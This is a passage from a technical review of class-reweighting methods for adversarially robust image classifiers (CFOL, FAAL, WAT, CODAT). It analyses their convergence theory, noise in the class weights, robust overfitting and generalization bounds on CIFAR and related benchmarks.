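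Earlier work on the chi-squared limit included the missing nonnegativity condition. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for weights on single examples and state exactly when those weights are nonnegative. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation as an upper bound on the worst case, and defines the divergence as infinite for negative weights.

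Duchi and Namkoong also had good reason to expect the condition to hold. Their limit shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. Their definition of the divergence includes a factor of 1/2, so a radius of $\rho/n$ corresponds to $\eta = 2\rho/n$. For independent, bounded losses, they prove that the formula is exact with high probability once $n$ is large enough. Their theorem requires $n$ to be at least 44 times the squared range of the losses divided by their variance. Since the variance cannot exceed a quarter of the squared range, $n$ must be at least 176. CODAT uses a fixed radius and has classes in place of examples. CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100, and these classes are not a random sample.

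Their other result holds for any $n$ and bounds the error of the formula. The true worst case exceeds the mean by at least $\sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(L)} - M\eta$, where $M$ is the range of the losses. For the ten example risks at $\eta=0.3$, this is $0.091 - 0.15$, which is negative, so the bound is uninformative even though the formula is exact here.

Duchi and Namkoong preferred the robust objective to a variance penalty because it is easier to optimize. Penalizing the standard deviation can make the problem non-convex even when every loss is convex in the parameters. The exact worst case over nonnegative weights stays convex, because it is a maximum of convex functions, and it never decreases when a loss increases. CODAT's formula keeps these properties only while its weights are nonnegative. Neural networks are non-convex anyway, so for them the main problem with negative weights is that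 the objective can decrease when a loss increases.

The exact version takes almost no computation. When the formula gives a negative weight, one can set the easiest class's weight to zero, solve again for the remaining classes under the same chi-squared limit, and repeat until no weight is negative. For the ten example risks at $\eta=2$, this removes the five easiest classes and gives the weights in the last column of the table.

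## Stability and convergence during training

Convergence can mean that the class weights stop changing, that the training loss levels off, or that the final model comes close to the lowest worst-class risk any model can reach. Users care only about the third, and neither of the others guarantees it.

Class weights can converge to a bad solution. For example, if one class has too many wrong labels to improve, CFOL's weight for it can rise to the 55% maximum and stay there.

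A model can also be close to the best solution while the weights never settle. Suppose two classes have losses $2+\theta$ and $2-\theta$, so the lowest possible worst-class loss is 2, at $\theta=0$. Write $d = p_1 - p_2$ for the difference between the class weights, which lies between $-1$ and 1. In each round the players take small gradient steps of size $a$ and $b$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - a\,d, \qquad d \leftarrow d + b\,\theta$$

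The weights lag behind the losses, so $\theta$ has overshot zero by the time the weights are equal. The iterates drift away from the balanced point and end up circling it, with $\theta$ swinging by about $\sqrt{a/b}$ in each direction. If both players use equal steps, the worst-class loss keeps returning to about 3. If the class player's step is a hundred times the model player's, the worst-class loss stays below about 2.1, although the weights still swing all the way from one class to the other.

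### What theory offers for non-convex losses

The weighted loss $\sum_k p_k L_k(\theta)$ is linear, and therefore concave, in the class weights $p$, but for a neural network it isn't convex in $\theta$. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024) analyse such nonconvex-concave problems in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*. They prove that simple gradient steps on both $\theta$ and $p$ lead to an approximately stationary point of the worst-case loss $V(\theta)$, provided that the step size for $p$ is much larger than the one for $\theta$. They note that with equal step sizes, the iterates can cycle or diverge.

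A smooth function has zero gradient at a stationary point, but $V$ is a maximum of several losses, so it has a kink wherever two classes tie for the worst loss. The best worst-class model often lies on such a kink. *Weakly-Convex Concave Min-Max Optimization* (2018) uses $|x|$ as an example. The only stationary point of $|x|$ is 0, but the slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere else, however close $x$ is to 0. Checking for a small gradient is therefore a poor way to tell whether training is near the minimum.

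The usual remedy is to measure the gradient of a smoothed function, the Moreau envelope:

$$V_\lambda(\theta) = \min_{w}\Big\{V(w) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|w-\theta\|^2\Big\}$$

For $|x|$, the envelope has slope $x/\lambda$ near zero, which shrinks as $x$ approaches the minimum. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) counts a point as approximately stationary when the envelope's gradient norm is at most a small tolerance $s$. The original function may still be steep at such a point, but it has a small slope at some point nearby, as *Efficient Search of First-Order Nash Equilibria in Nonconvex-Concave Smooth Min-Max Problems* (2020) explains.

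The guaranteed convergence is slow. When gradients are estimated from random samples, Lin and colleagues' method needs on the order of $s^{-8}$ gradient evaluations to reach tolerance $s$, so halving the tolerance multiplies that number by 256. The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from the whole run, not to the final model. Lin and colleagues extend the result to losses with kinks, citing ReLU networks as a motivation. However, the extension requires a loss that becomes convex when a large enough quadratic is added, and ReLU networks can have downward kinks that no added quadratic can make convex.

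A stationary point of $V$ can also be no better than guessing. If all the weights and biases in a network with hidden layers are zero, the network gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10 on every image, and no attack changes this. All the class losses equal $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so equal class weights are a worst case. Under equal weights, the classes' contributions to the gradient of each output bias cancel, and every other gradient is zero, so the network is an exact stationary point. Training from a random start avoids this point, but the theorem doesn't distinguish it from a good solution.

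Qi, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, come closer to a guarantee of quality. They put a weight on each of $n$ examples and subtract a KL penalty instead of imposing a limit. The inner maximum then has a closed form, and training minimizes

$$\lambda \ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i(\theta)/\lambda}\Big)$$

For smooth, bounded losses, their method reaches a gradient of size $s$ with on the order of $s^{-3}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Halving $s$ therefore takes about 8 times as many samples, instead of 256 times as many. To show that the loss itself is close to its minimum, they add the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss. Every stationary point is then a global minimum. The all-zero network violates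 this condition whenever a better network exists, so for ordinary networks the condition can hold at most in the region that training visits. Their method also differs from the class methods in weighting single examples, though the same formula works with class losses in place of $\ell_i$.

Recent work hasn't closed this gap. *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) still measures progress by stationarity. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) notes that most DRO guarantees cover only convex problems, and it studies a single neuron.

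### Where the training methods depart from the theory

CFOL and WAT reverse the step-size condition because their class weights change more slowly than the network. CFOL's weights need about 100 epochs to react clearly to a 10-point gap in error, during which the network makes some 39,000 updates. WAT's weights stay fixed for a whole epoch. FAAL and CODAT adapt the class weights quickly, as the theory requires, but compute them from one batch. The worst weighted loss is on average higher on a batch than on the full data, because the maximum also reflects chance differences in the batch. The gradient computed from the batch is therefore biased, whereas Lin and colleagues assume unbiased gradients.

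The theory also requires both players to share one loss. CFOL and FAAL use different losses for the two players, and WAT measures the two players' losses on different images. CODAT does use a shared loss, but its formula equals the worst-case loss only while the weights are nonnegative.

An approximate attack weakens the guarantee further. If PGD found the worst perturbation of every image, the gradient there would be a gradient of the true robust loss. Following the gradient at a weaker perturbation can increase that loss. Suppose an image has two dangerous perturbations, with losses $1.0+\theta$ and $1.2-\theta$, and the model is at $\theta=0$. If PGD finds only the first, a training step might lower $\theta$ to $-0.1$. The loss that PGD measures falls from 1.0 to 0.9, while the true worst loss rises from 1.2 to 1.3. Lin and colleagues describe this problem for inexact inner maximization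 in general. Their own proof avoids it only because the inner problem is concave, and a neural network's loss isn't concave in the perturbation. Most of the results they survey for nonconcave inner problems are local or asymptotic.

The same error can affect the class player. In the ERM network described at the start, AutoAttack reduced accuracy on the weakest class by more than twice as many points as it reduced average accuracy. If the training attack misses perturbations unevenly in this way, the class player underestimates the loss on the classes that most need weight.

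### What happens as the class player gets stronger

Since theory gives no usable prediction, the best evidence comes from experiments that strengthen the class player step by step. The table lists such results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pethick and colleagues ran the CFOL and LCVaR experiments and tested with 20-step PGD. Li and Liu ran the WAT experiments, and the table gives their AutoAttack results. Accuracies are percentages, in the same order as the settings.

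| Method | Setting, from weak to strong | Worst class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFOL, mean of three runs | $\gamma$ = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 27.2, 29.7, 30.8 | 51.1, 50.9, 50.1 |
| CFOL, single runs | step size 1, 2, 5, 10 ($\times 10^{-6}$) | 27.0, 32.0, 30.0, 28.5 | 50.8, 50.1, 49.6, 49.3 |
| LCVaR, single runs | $\alpha$ = 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 17.6, 24.4, 18.9, 12.5, 15.9 | 52.5, 51.7, 51.0, 51.2, 48.8 |
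| WAT | $\eta$ = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | 22.6, 28.1, 30.1, 31.1 | 47.7, 47.1, 46.0, 44.0 |

In CFOL, lowering $\gamma$ draws fewer images uniformly and lets one class receive more of the weight, up to 19%, 37% and 55% at the three settings tested. Worst-class accuracy rose with each reduction, but the standard deviations across runs were 3.3, 1.4 and 5.2 points, so three runs can't establish the order of the settings. The gain over ERM, whose worst-class accuracy averaged 20.7% over three runs, is clearer. Setting $\gamma=0.9$ produced about two-thirds of the full gain and lowered average accuracy by half a point. Pethick and colleagues tested no value below 0.5, so the results don't show whether letting one class take nearly all the weight would do harm.

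As the step size increased, CFOL's worst-class accuracy rose and then fell. The 3.5-point fall is smaller than the spread between runs at the best setting, so it may be due to chance. Average accuracy declined steadily, and this trend is more reliable because average accuracy varies by only a few tenths of a point between runs.

WAT has diminishing returns as $\eta$ increases, but it does not break down. Raising $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased worst-class accuracy by 7.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.6. Raising it again to 0.5 increased worst-class accuracy by only one point and reduced average accuracy by two. This last step lowered worst-class accuracy under the CW attack from 33.3% to 32.5%, but raised it under 100-step PGD from 36.6% to 37.5%.

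CODAT shows the clearest peak in worst-class accuracy as $\eta$ increases. Zhi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at each of 20 values of $\eta$ from 0.1 to 2.0 and tested each network with 100-step PGD and with CW. Worst-class accuracy rose at first and then fell, while average accuracy fell throughout. The best value was 0.3, CODAT's usual setting for this network. Zhi and colleagues warn that training often fails at large values.

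They attribute the rise to a wider choice of class weights, which is plausible. They attribute the decline to excessive conservatism, but this is hard to reconcile with how the other methods behave. At $\eta=2$, the chi-squared limit lets one class have up to 52% of the weight, slightly less than CFOL and FAAL allow at their usual settings. The limit also lets four classes share all the weight, which CFOL and FAAL don't allow, but WAT does, and WAT still worked at its strongest setting.

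Negative weights, the flaw in CODAT's formula described earlier, could also explain the decline. A class gets a negative weight when its loss is more than $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ standard deviations below the mean. This threshold is 1.8 standard deviations at $\eta=0.3$ but only 0.7 at $\eta=2$, and the easiest of ten classes usually lies more than one standard deviation below the mean. At the upper end of the range, training would therefore raise the loss on the easiest classes in most batches, which would lower average accuracy and could eventually wreck the model. The published results can't separate the two explanations, but a small experiment could. If the decline persists when the same runs are repeated with the exact nonnegative weights, negative weights were not the cause.

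The LCVaR results suggest that batch noise also plays a part. At $\alpha=0.1$, LCVaR puts all the weight on the class with the highest loss in the current batch, and worst-class accuracy was 15.9%, against 23.5% for ERM. At $\alpha=0.2$, where the cap on one class is close to CFOL's, it was 12.5%. These are single runs, and even $\alpha=0.9$, which barely differs from equal weights, was 6 points below ERM. Still, the two smallest values of $\alpha$ gave the two lowest results. CFOL did well with a similar cap, but it builds up its weights over many epochs, whereas LCVaR sets them afresh in every batch.

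### Noise in the class weights

A CIFAR-10 batch has only about 13 images per class, so the batch error of a class with a true error of 50% has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If the ten example risks from the previous section are treated as error rates, with the hardest class at 80% and the next at 70%, the second-hardest class has a higher batch error than the hardest in roughly a quarter of batches. The expected variance across classes in a batch is about 0.044, compared with a true variance of 0.028, so more than a third of the variance that CODAT penalizes is due to chance.

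*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* reports that FAAL's weights "vary significantly for different batches" and treats this as a strength, since the method adapts to every batch. Averaged over training, the weights were higher for the weak classes. But a class's true loss changes little between batches, so much of the variation must be noise.

Unequal weights also make the gradient itself noisier. If all images are equally noisy and the classes are equally common in the batch, a weighted average over $B$ images is as noisy as a plain average over

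$$\frac{B}{1+\chi^2(p,\mathcal{U})}$$

images. With $B=128$, CODAT's usual limit of 0.3 leaves the equivalent of 98 images, and a limit of 2 leaves 43. FAAL's weights for the ten example risks leave 42. LCVaR leaves 26 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 13 at $\alpha=0.1$.

On CIFAR-100 the problem is worse. A given class is missing from 28% of batches and has exactly one image in another 36%, so its loss depends on at most one image in nearly two batches out of three. FAAL gives an absent class a margin loss of $-1$, which also uses up part of the KL limit. Suppose 28 classes are absent, 62 have a margin loss of 0 and ten have 0.5. If the solver left out the absent classes, a limit of 0.05 would let it give each hard class 2.3 times the weight of an ordinary one. With the absent classes at $-1$, it uses much of the limit to move weight away from them, and the ratio drops to 1.6. Every class is absent equally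 often, so the rule doesn't favour any of them in the long run, but it weakens the emphasis on the hard ones. The pseudocode of Zhi and colleagues has no rule for absent classes.

Random noise has very little effect on CFOL's weights. Over 100 epochs at the published step size, noise changes a class's score by about 0.01, while a persistent 10-point gap in error changes the score by 1.

WAT averages over more images than a batch holds, but it uses the same validation images in every epoch, so their sampling error never averages out. With 30 images per class on CIFAR-100, a class's validation error can easily be 9 points too high. If the losses were error rates, this excess alone would multiply the class's weight by 2.5 over 100 epochs at $\eta=0.1$.

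### Updating every batch or every epoch

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* argues against basing weights on past epochs or validation images, because random batches can quickly shift the class distribution and the model's bias, so old measurements may no longer apply. Such weights do lag, and with Hedge the lag is longer than one epoch because the losses accumulate. If one class has a loss 0.5 higher than another for 60 epochs and then 0.5 lower, its weight stays higher for another 60 epochs, whatever the step size. But weights that respond to every shift also respond to noise. A running average over the last hundred batches, about a quarter of an epoch, would reduce the 14-point standard deviation to 1.4 points with little delay, though none of the four methods uses one.

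Either way, training takes little extra time. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* compares the methods on one GPU, using a Preact-ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100.

| Method | Minutes per epoch, CIFAR-10 | Minutes per epoch, CIFAR-100 | Weights or margins change | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 2.63 | 2.68 | never | no |
| FAAL | 2.69 | 2.73 | every batch | no |
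| FRL | 2.73 | 2.80 | every epoch | yes |
| CFA | 2.75 | 2.78 | every epoch | yes |
| WAT | 2.88 | 3.00 | every epoch | yes |

On CIFAR-10, FAAL takes about 2% longer than TRADES, or roughly 9 milliseconds more per batch. WAT takes about 10% longer, which adds 50 minutes to a 200-epoch run of just under nine hours. WAT also holds out 6% of the training images, which may well matter more than the extra time.

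### Mixing, late starts and weight averaging

CFOL's uniform draws stabilize training as well as the estimates, because the network continues to train on even the easiest classes. With a hundred classes, however, an easy class averages only 0.6 images per batch and is missing from about half of the batches.

FAAL instead delays class weighting. When *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* trains networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, it starts the solver for the class weights after epoch 100 with $\tau=0.25$ and raises $\tau$ to 0.5 after epoch 150. On CIFAR-100, it trains for 100 epochs, starts the solver after epoch 75 with $\tau=0.025$, and raises $\tau$ to 0.05 after epoch 90. According to the paper, the solver starts late because gaps between classes mean little until a model has some robustness on average.

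The learning rate also drops by a factor of ten at each of these epochs, so FAAL's weights act only at learning rates of 0.01 or less, as they do in its two-epoch fine-tuning. At a tenth of the learning rate, training goes through ten times as many sets of class weights before the network moves a given distance, and much of their noise cancels. The lower rate also brings training closer to the theory, in which the model changes slowly and the class player quickly. CODAT applies its full limit from the first epoch, at a learning rate of 0.1. The lower learning rate may be why FAAL tolerates weights about as uneven as those of CODAT at $\eta=2$.

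When training from scratch, FAAL also averages the network's parameters over time, again only after epoch 100, to make performance more stable. In the two-class game above, such an average would settle near $\theta=0$ even while the players kept circling. Averaging isn't guaranteed to work for a neural network, but it usually works well on parameters from nearby steps of the same run.

Parameter averaging makes FAAL's results harder to interpret. A Preact-ResNet-18 trained from scratch with FAAL reached an average accuracy of 49.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.4% for the plain PGD network. Fine-tuning that PGD network with FAAL lowered its average to 45.5%. Class weights generally lower the average, so parameter averaging probably accounts for at least part of the increase, but the paper reports no run that separates the effects of class weights and parameter averaging.

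### Choosing the epoch

Adversarial training tends to overfit late in a run, so researchers usually keep the network from the epoch that performs best on held-out images. As described earlier, choosing that epoch by worst-class instead of average robust accuracy helped ERM's weakest class on CIFAR-10 much more than CFOL's. Pethick and colleagues also report a gain of 4.1 points for FOL and only 0.1 for LCVaR. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the weakest class rose from 0% to 2% for ERM and stayed at 4% for CFOL.

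ERM's accuracy on its weakest class therefore varies considerably between epochs with similar average accuracy. CFOL users can keep the usual criterion, as the paper recommends. However, insensitivity to the criterion doesn't by itself make a method good, since LCVaR barely changed and stayed at about 24%.

The accuracy of some classes also rises and then falls under CFOL and FOL in the curves that Pethick and colleagues plot on held-out images. Accuracy on airplanes drops at epoch 100, when the learning rate falls. They call the pattern curious but don't explain it. Perhaps the lower learning rate lets the network fit the current weighted loss more closely, and by then airplanes, an easier class, carry less weight than the hard classes. The drop would then be part of the trade-off made by the worst-class objective rather than a sign of instability.

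## From training loss to test accuracy on the worst class

Lowering the worst class's loss on the training images may not help on new images. A large network can fit every class in the training data, and then every weighting of the classes gives a loss near zero. The class that does worst in training can also differ from the one that does worst in testing.

### Networks that fit every group

Sagawa and colleagues encountered the first problem with group DRO on clean data, when they fine-tuned large pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the network predicts whether the hair is blond or dark. Hair colour and gender define four groups, the smallest of which is 1,387 blond men. In MultiNLI, the language task mentioned earlier, the network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.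 The groups combine this label with the presence of words such as "never".

They trained each network in up to three ways: to convergence with standard settings, with 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters), or for only a few epochs. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
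|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
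| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods fitted even the worst group's training data almost perfectly. A model with zero loss on every example minimizes both the average and the worst-group loss, however the groups are weighted. Group DRO gained nothing in worst-group test accuracy on CelebA and 0.7 points on MultiNLI. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that the two methods performed similarly. Such a gain is possible because two networks that fit the same training data perfectly can still differ on new data.

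Stronger regularization forces the network to make some training errors, and the objective determines which groups they fall on. Under ERM they fell on the smallest groups, and group DRO prevented this. Comparing the two methods within a row exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because the same regularization made ERM worse on the image tasks. Group DRO's best result was higher than ERM's best by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

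Even with the strong penalty, the smallest group on Waterbirds lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and testing, while the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. The same correction would have no effect on CIFAR-10, because all classes are equally large and would receive the same addition.

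### Why class weights can lose their effect

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks for 1,000 epochs to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, using fixed class weights with ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. By the end, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights. The networks had long since fitted all the training images, and test accuracy was between 80% and 85% whatever the weights.

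A problem with two training images shows why. Put a cat at $x=-1$ and a dog at $x=1$, and let the classifier predict "dog" when $ax+b$ is positive. For images that are clearly on the right side, the cross-entropy is close to an exponential, so with a weight of 256 on the dog the loss is approximately

$$256\,e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-(a-b)}$$

For a given $a$, the best $b$ is $\tfrac12\ln 256 \approx 2.77$, which puts the threshold at $-2.77/a$. At $a=3$ the threshold is $-0.92$, very close to the cat. But both images are on the correct side of the threshold, so gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by increasing $a$. At $a=30$ the threshold is $-0.09$, and it keeps moving towards zero, which is where equal weights would put it.

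An L2 penalty stops $a$ from growing, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments it preserved part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't limit the size of the parameters, did not. Batch normalization also preserved some of the effect, but they could not establish why. Deleting images from one class had a lasting effect too, but CFOL's sampling is closer to weighting, because it keeps every image and changes only how often each one appears.

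*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of these findings and extends it to weights learned during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) goes further and covers every algorithm that repeatedly minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, including group DRO, even if the weights change at each step.

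The proof is short for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step adds some linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever weights the training examples have. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly. Every weighting that drives the training loss to zero from the same starting point therefore ends at the same model.

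| Model and loss | Main conditions | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | Training loss goes to zero | The same model as ERM |
| Very wide network, squared loss | Weights converge to positive values; small learning rate | Nearly the same predictions as ERM |
| Linear, logistic loss | Weights stay clear of zero; training loss goes to zero; the direction of the parameters converges | The classifier with the largest margin, as for ERM |
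| Very wide network, logistic loss, L2 penalty | Weights converge to positive values; small learning rate; training error stays very low | The labels of a largest-margin classifier, except near its boundary |

All four results also assume linearly independent inputs, or gradients in the case of networks, and training without early stopping.

For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if the regularized training loss falls below $\epsilon$, a weighted model's predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$. Regularization can therefore make weighting matter only if it clearly worsens the fit to the training data, as it did for Sagawa and colleagues. The theory covers networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently. The gain on Waterbirds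 with standard settings suggests that they sometimes do.

### Does adversarial training fit its data?

CFOL and FAAL keep every class weight above a fixed minimum, so they meet the condition that the weights are bounded away from zero. In practice, they don't meet the condition that the training loss goes to zero.

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.4% on test images and 7.5 points more on training images. The network therefore still misclassified about 45% of its training images under attack. A network with this much training error has to trade errors on one class against errors on another, like the strongly regularized networks of Sagawa and colleagues, so class weights can matter without any extra penalty.

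With longer training, this high robust training error keeps falling while the robust test error rises. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call this robust overfitting. Their wide network on CIFAR-10 reached its lowest robust test error, 43.2%, shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. By epoch 200 the error had risen to 51.4%. They found the same pattern on every dataset they tried.

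| Dataset and training | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Used alone, other remedies did no better than early stopping. On a smaller network, early stopping gave a robust test error of 46.9%, while penalties on the parameters and two ways of altering the training images gave errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images labelled by another network, which lowered the error to 40.2%.

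The network mentioned at the start in connection with AWP reached 84% robust accuracy on its training images in 200 epochs, and larger networks may fit their training data more closely. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, note that overparameterized networks can reach almost zero adversarial training error. They prove that some networks with arbitrarily small training error still do well on new attacked data if the classes are well separated and the perturbations suitably limited. If training error gets that low, class weights would probably lose influence late in training, much as they did for Byrd and Lipton. A simple test of this would be to compare CFOL with ERM at the last epoch instead of the best one.

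Early stopping works less well for single classes than for the average. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to choose the stopping epoch and came within 0.2 points of the lowest test error. But 1,000 images are only about 100 per class on CIFAR-10, so the standard error is 5 points for a class with 50% error, compared with 1.6 points for the average.

The class with the lowest robust accuracy can also differ between training and test images, as Jin and colleagues found in a wide network. The training and test rankings of the classes agreed even less after fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL. Jin and colleagues argue that this limits methods that weight classes by their training performance. They mistakenly include WAT, which sets its weights from validation losses. The objection fits CFOL, FAAL and CODAT better. Using validation images may not fully solve the problem, because FRL uses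 them too and the rankings still agreed less after fine-tuning with it.

### WAT's generalization bound

How much worse can the worst class be on new data? Li and Liu answer with a second theorem, which bounds the true worst-class robust risk by the one on the training data. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $B$, and each of the $K$ classes has $n/K$ of the $n$ training images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, according to the theorem, every model in the class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

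$$\max_k L_k \le \max_k \hat L_k + 2B\max_k \mathfrak{R}_k + 3B\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $L_k$ is the class robust risk and $\hat L_k$ is its estimate from the training images. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_k$ measures how closely the losses of a model in $\mathcal F$ can match random plus and minus signs on the images of class $k$. It is high when the models in $\mathcal F$ are flexible enough to fit noise.

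The last term covers sampling error and grows with the square root of $K$, because more classes mean fewer images in each. With 50,000 images, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, it is about 0.06 for ten classes and 0.18 for a hundred.

These figures are slightly too low. Li and Liu apply a known bound to each class separately, each with a 5% chance of failure, and take the maximum over the classes. The result holds only if every bound holds. If the failures were independent, at least one would occur 40% of the time with ten classes and 99% of the time with a hundred. The standard correction, a union bound, divides the permitted 5% among the classes by replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2K/\delta)$. The sampling term then becomes about 0.07 for ten classes and 0.27 for a hundred.

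The complexity term is a bigger obstacle. If a network is flexible enough to get any chosen subset of a class's images right and the rest wrong, $\mathfrak R_k$ is 1/2. For losses between 0 and 1, this term alone is then 1, so the bound is useless. Li and Liu estimate the complexity only for linear classifiers. Even for those, the training term in their printed bound is $K$ times an average error, so with ten classes it exceeds 1 whenever the average exceeds 10%.

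The theorem covers every model in $\mathcal F$, including one trained by ERM, so their remark that the bounds apply only to methods that optimize the worst-class risk is incorrect. Worst-class training can lower the first term on the right-hand side, but the theorem gives it no special guarantee about the gap between training and test data.

### Penalizing the confusion matrix

Jin and colleagues derive a method without a class player from a different bound. They use the robust confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of class $j$'s images that the network labels as class $i$ under attack. The diagonal is set to zero, so column $j$ adds up to the robust error of class $j$. The largest column sum, written $\|C\|_1$, is the worst-class error.

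Their bound replaces the largest column sum on the training data with the spectral norm $\|C\|_2$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector:

$$\|C_{\text{new}}\|_1 \le \nu\,\|C_{\text{train},\gamma}\|_2 + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2 K}{(m-8K)\,\gamma^2}\Big[\Phi + \ln\frac{hm}{\delta}\Big]}\right)$$

The smallest class has $m$ training images, and the network has $h$ layers. A training image counts as an error unless its true class outscores every other class by more than the margin $\gamma$. The quantity $\Phi$ grows with the network's depth and width, the size of its weights and the attack budget. The factor $\nu$ converts one norm to the other and can be as large as $\sqrt K$.

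The proof uses the PAC-Bayes method, which first bounds the errors of a network with random noise in its weights. The bound is tighter when the resulting distribution of weights is closer to one fixed before training. Jin and colleagues then choose noise too small to change any score by more than a quarter of the margin, so the result also applies to the network without noise. A further step extends the result to attacked images.

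Several premises fail in the experiments:

- The bound requires $m > 8K$. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class and $8K = 800$, so the bound does not apply there.
- It requires a positive margin, but one of the two main settings is $\gamma=0$, where the second term is infinite.
- It covers plain feedforward networks and attacks limited in the $\ell_2$ norm. The experiments use residual networks and mostly $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

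The value of $\nu$ is also doubtful. Jin and colleagues generated a million random ten-class matrices, found no value above 1.16, and concluded that the bound is tight. But real confusion matrices have hard and easy classes. Suppose one class has an error of 80% and the other nine have 40%, with each class's errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. The spectral norm is then 0.46, so $\nu$ must be at least 1.75. With the guaranteed value of $\sqrt{10}$, the first term is 1.45, which exceeds the maximum possible error of 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee, though it does suggest a quantity to penalize.

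The penalty needs a workaround because error counts have no useful gradient. Once per epoch, the method computes the confusion matrix on the training set and finds how strongly each entry affects the spectral norm. This sensitivity is $u_iv_j$, where $u$ and $v$ are the unit vectors that belong to the largest singular value. During the epoch, each batch contributes the gradient

$$\alpha\sum_{i\ne j} u_i v_j\,\nabla_\theta \tilde L_{ij}$$

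where $\tilde L_{ij}$ is a smooth loss on the images of class $j$ that the network labels as $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ordinary adversarial loss stays in place with equal class weights.

Jin and colleagues present this as an alternative to explicit reweighting, but the formula does give some errors more weight than others. The two norms make the relation clear:

$$\|C\|_1 = \max_{p\in\Delta_K}\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,p_j, \qquad \|C\|_2 = \max_{\|u\|=\|v\|=1}\sum_{i,j} u_i\,C_{ij}\,v_j$$

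The class player solves the first problem by choosing class weights $p$. In the second problem, a matrix decomposition gives a weight to each pair of a true class and a wrong label. In the example, a mistake on the hard class gets about twice the weight of a mistake between two easier classes. The penalty therefore shifts training towards the hard class more gently than the largest column sum would, and it depends on which wrong labels the model predicts.

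Each cell in the table gives a method's average and worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The first column is for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and the others are for fine-tuned WideResNet-34-10 networks. FAAL used plain PGD training in the first column and AWP in the others.

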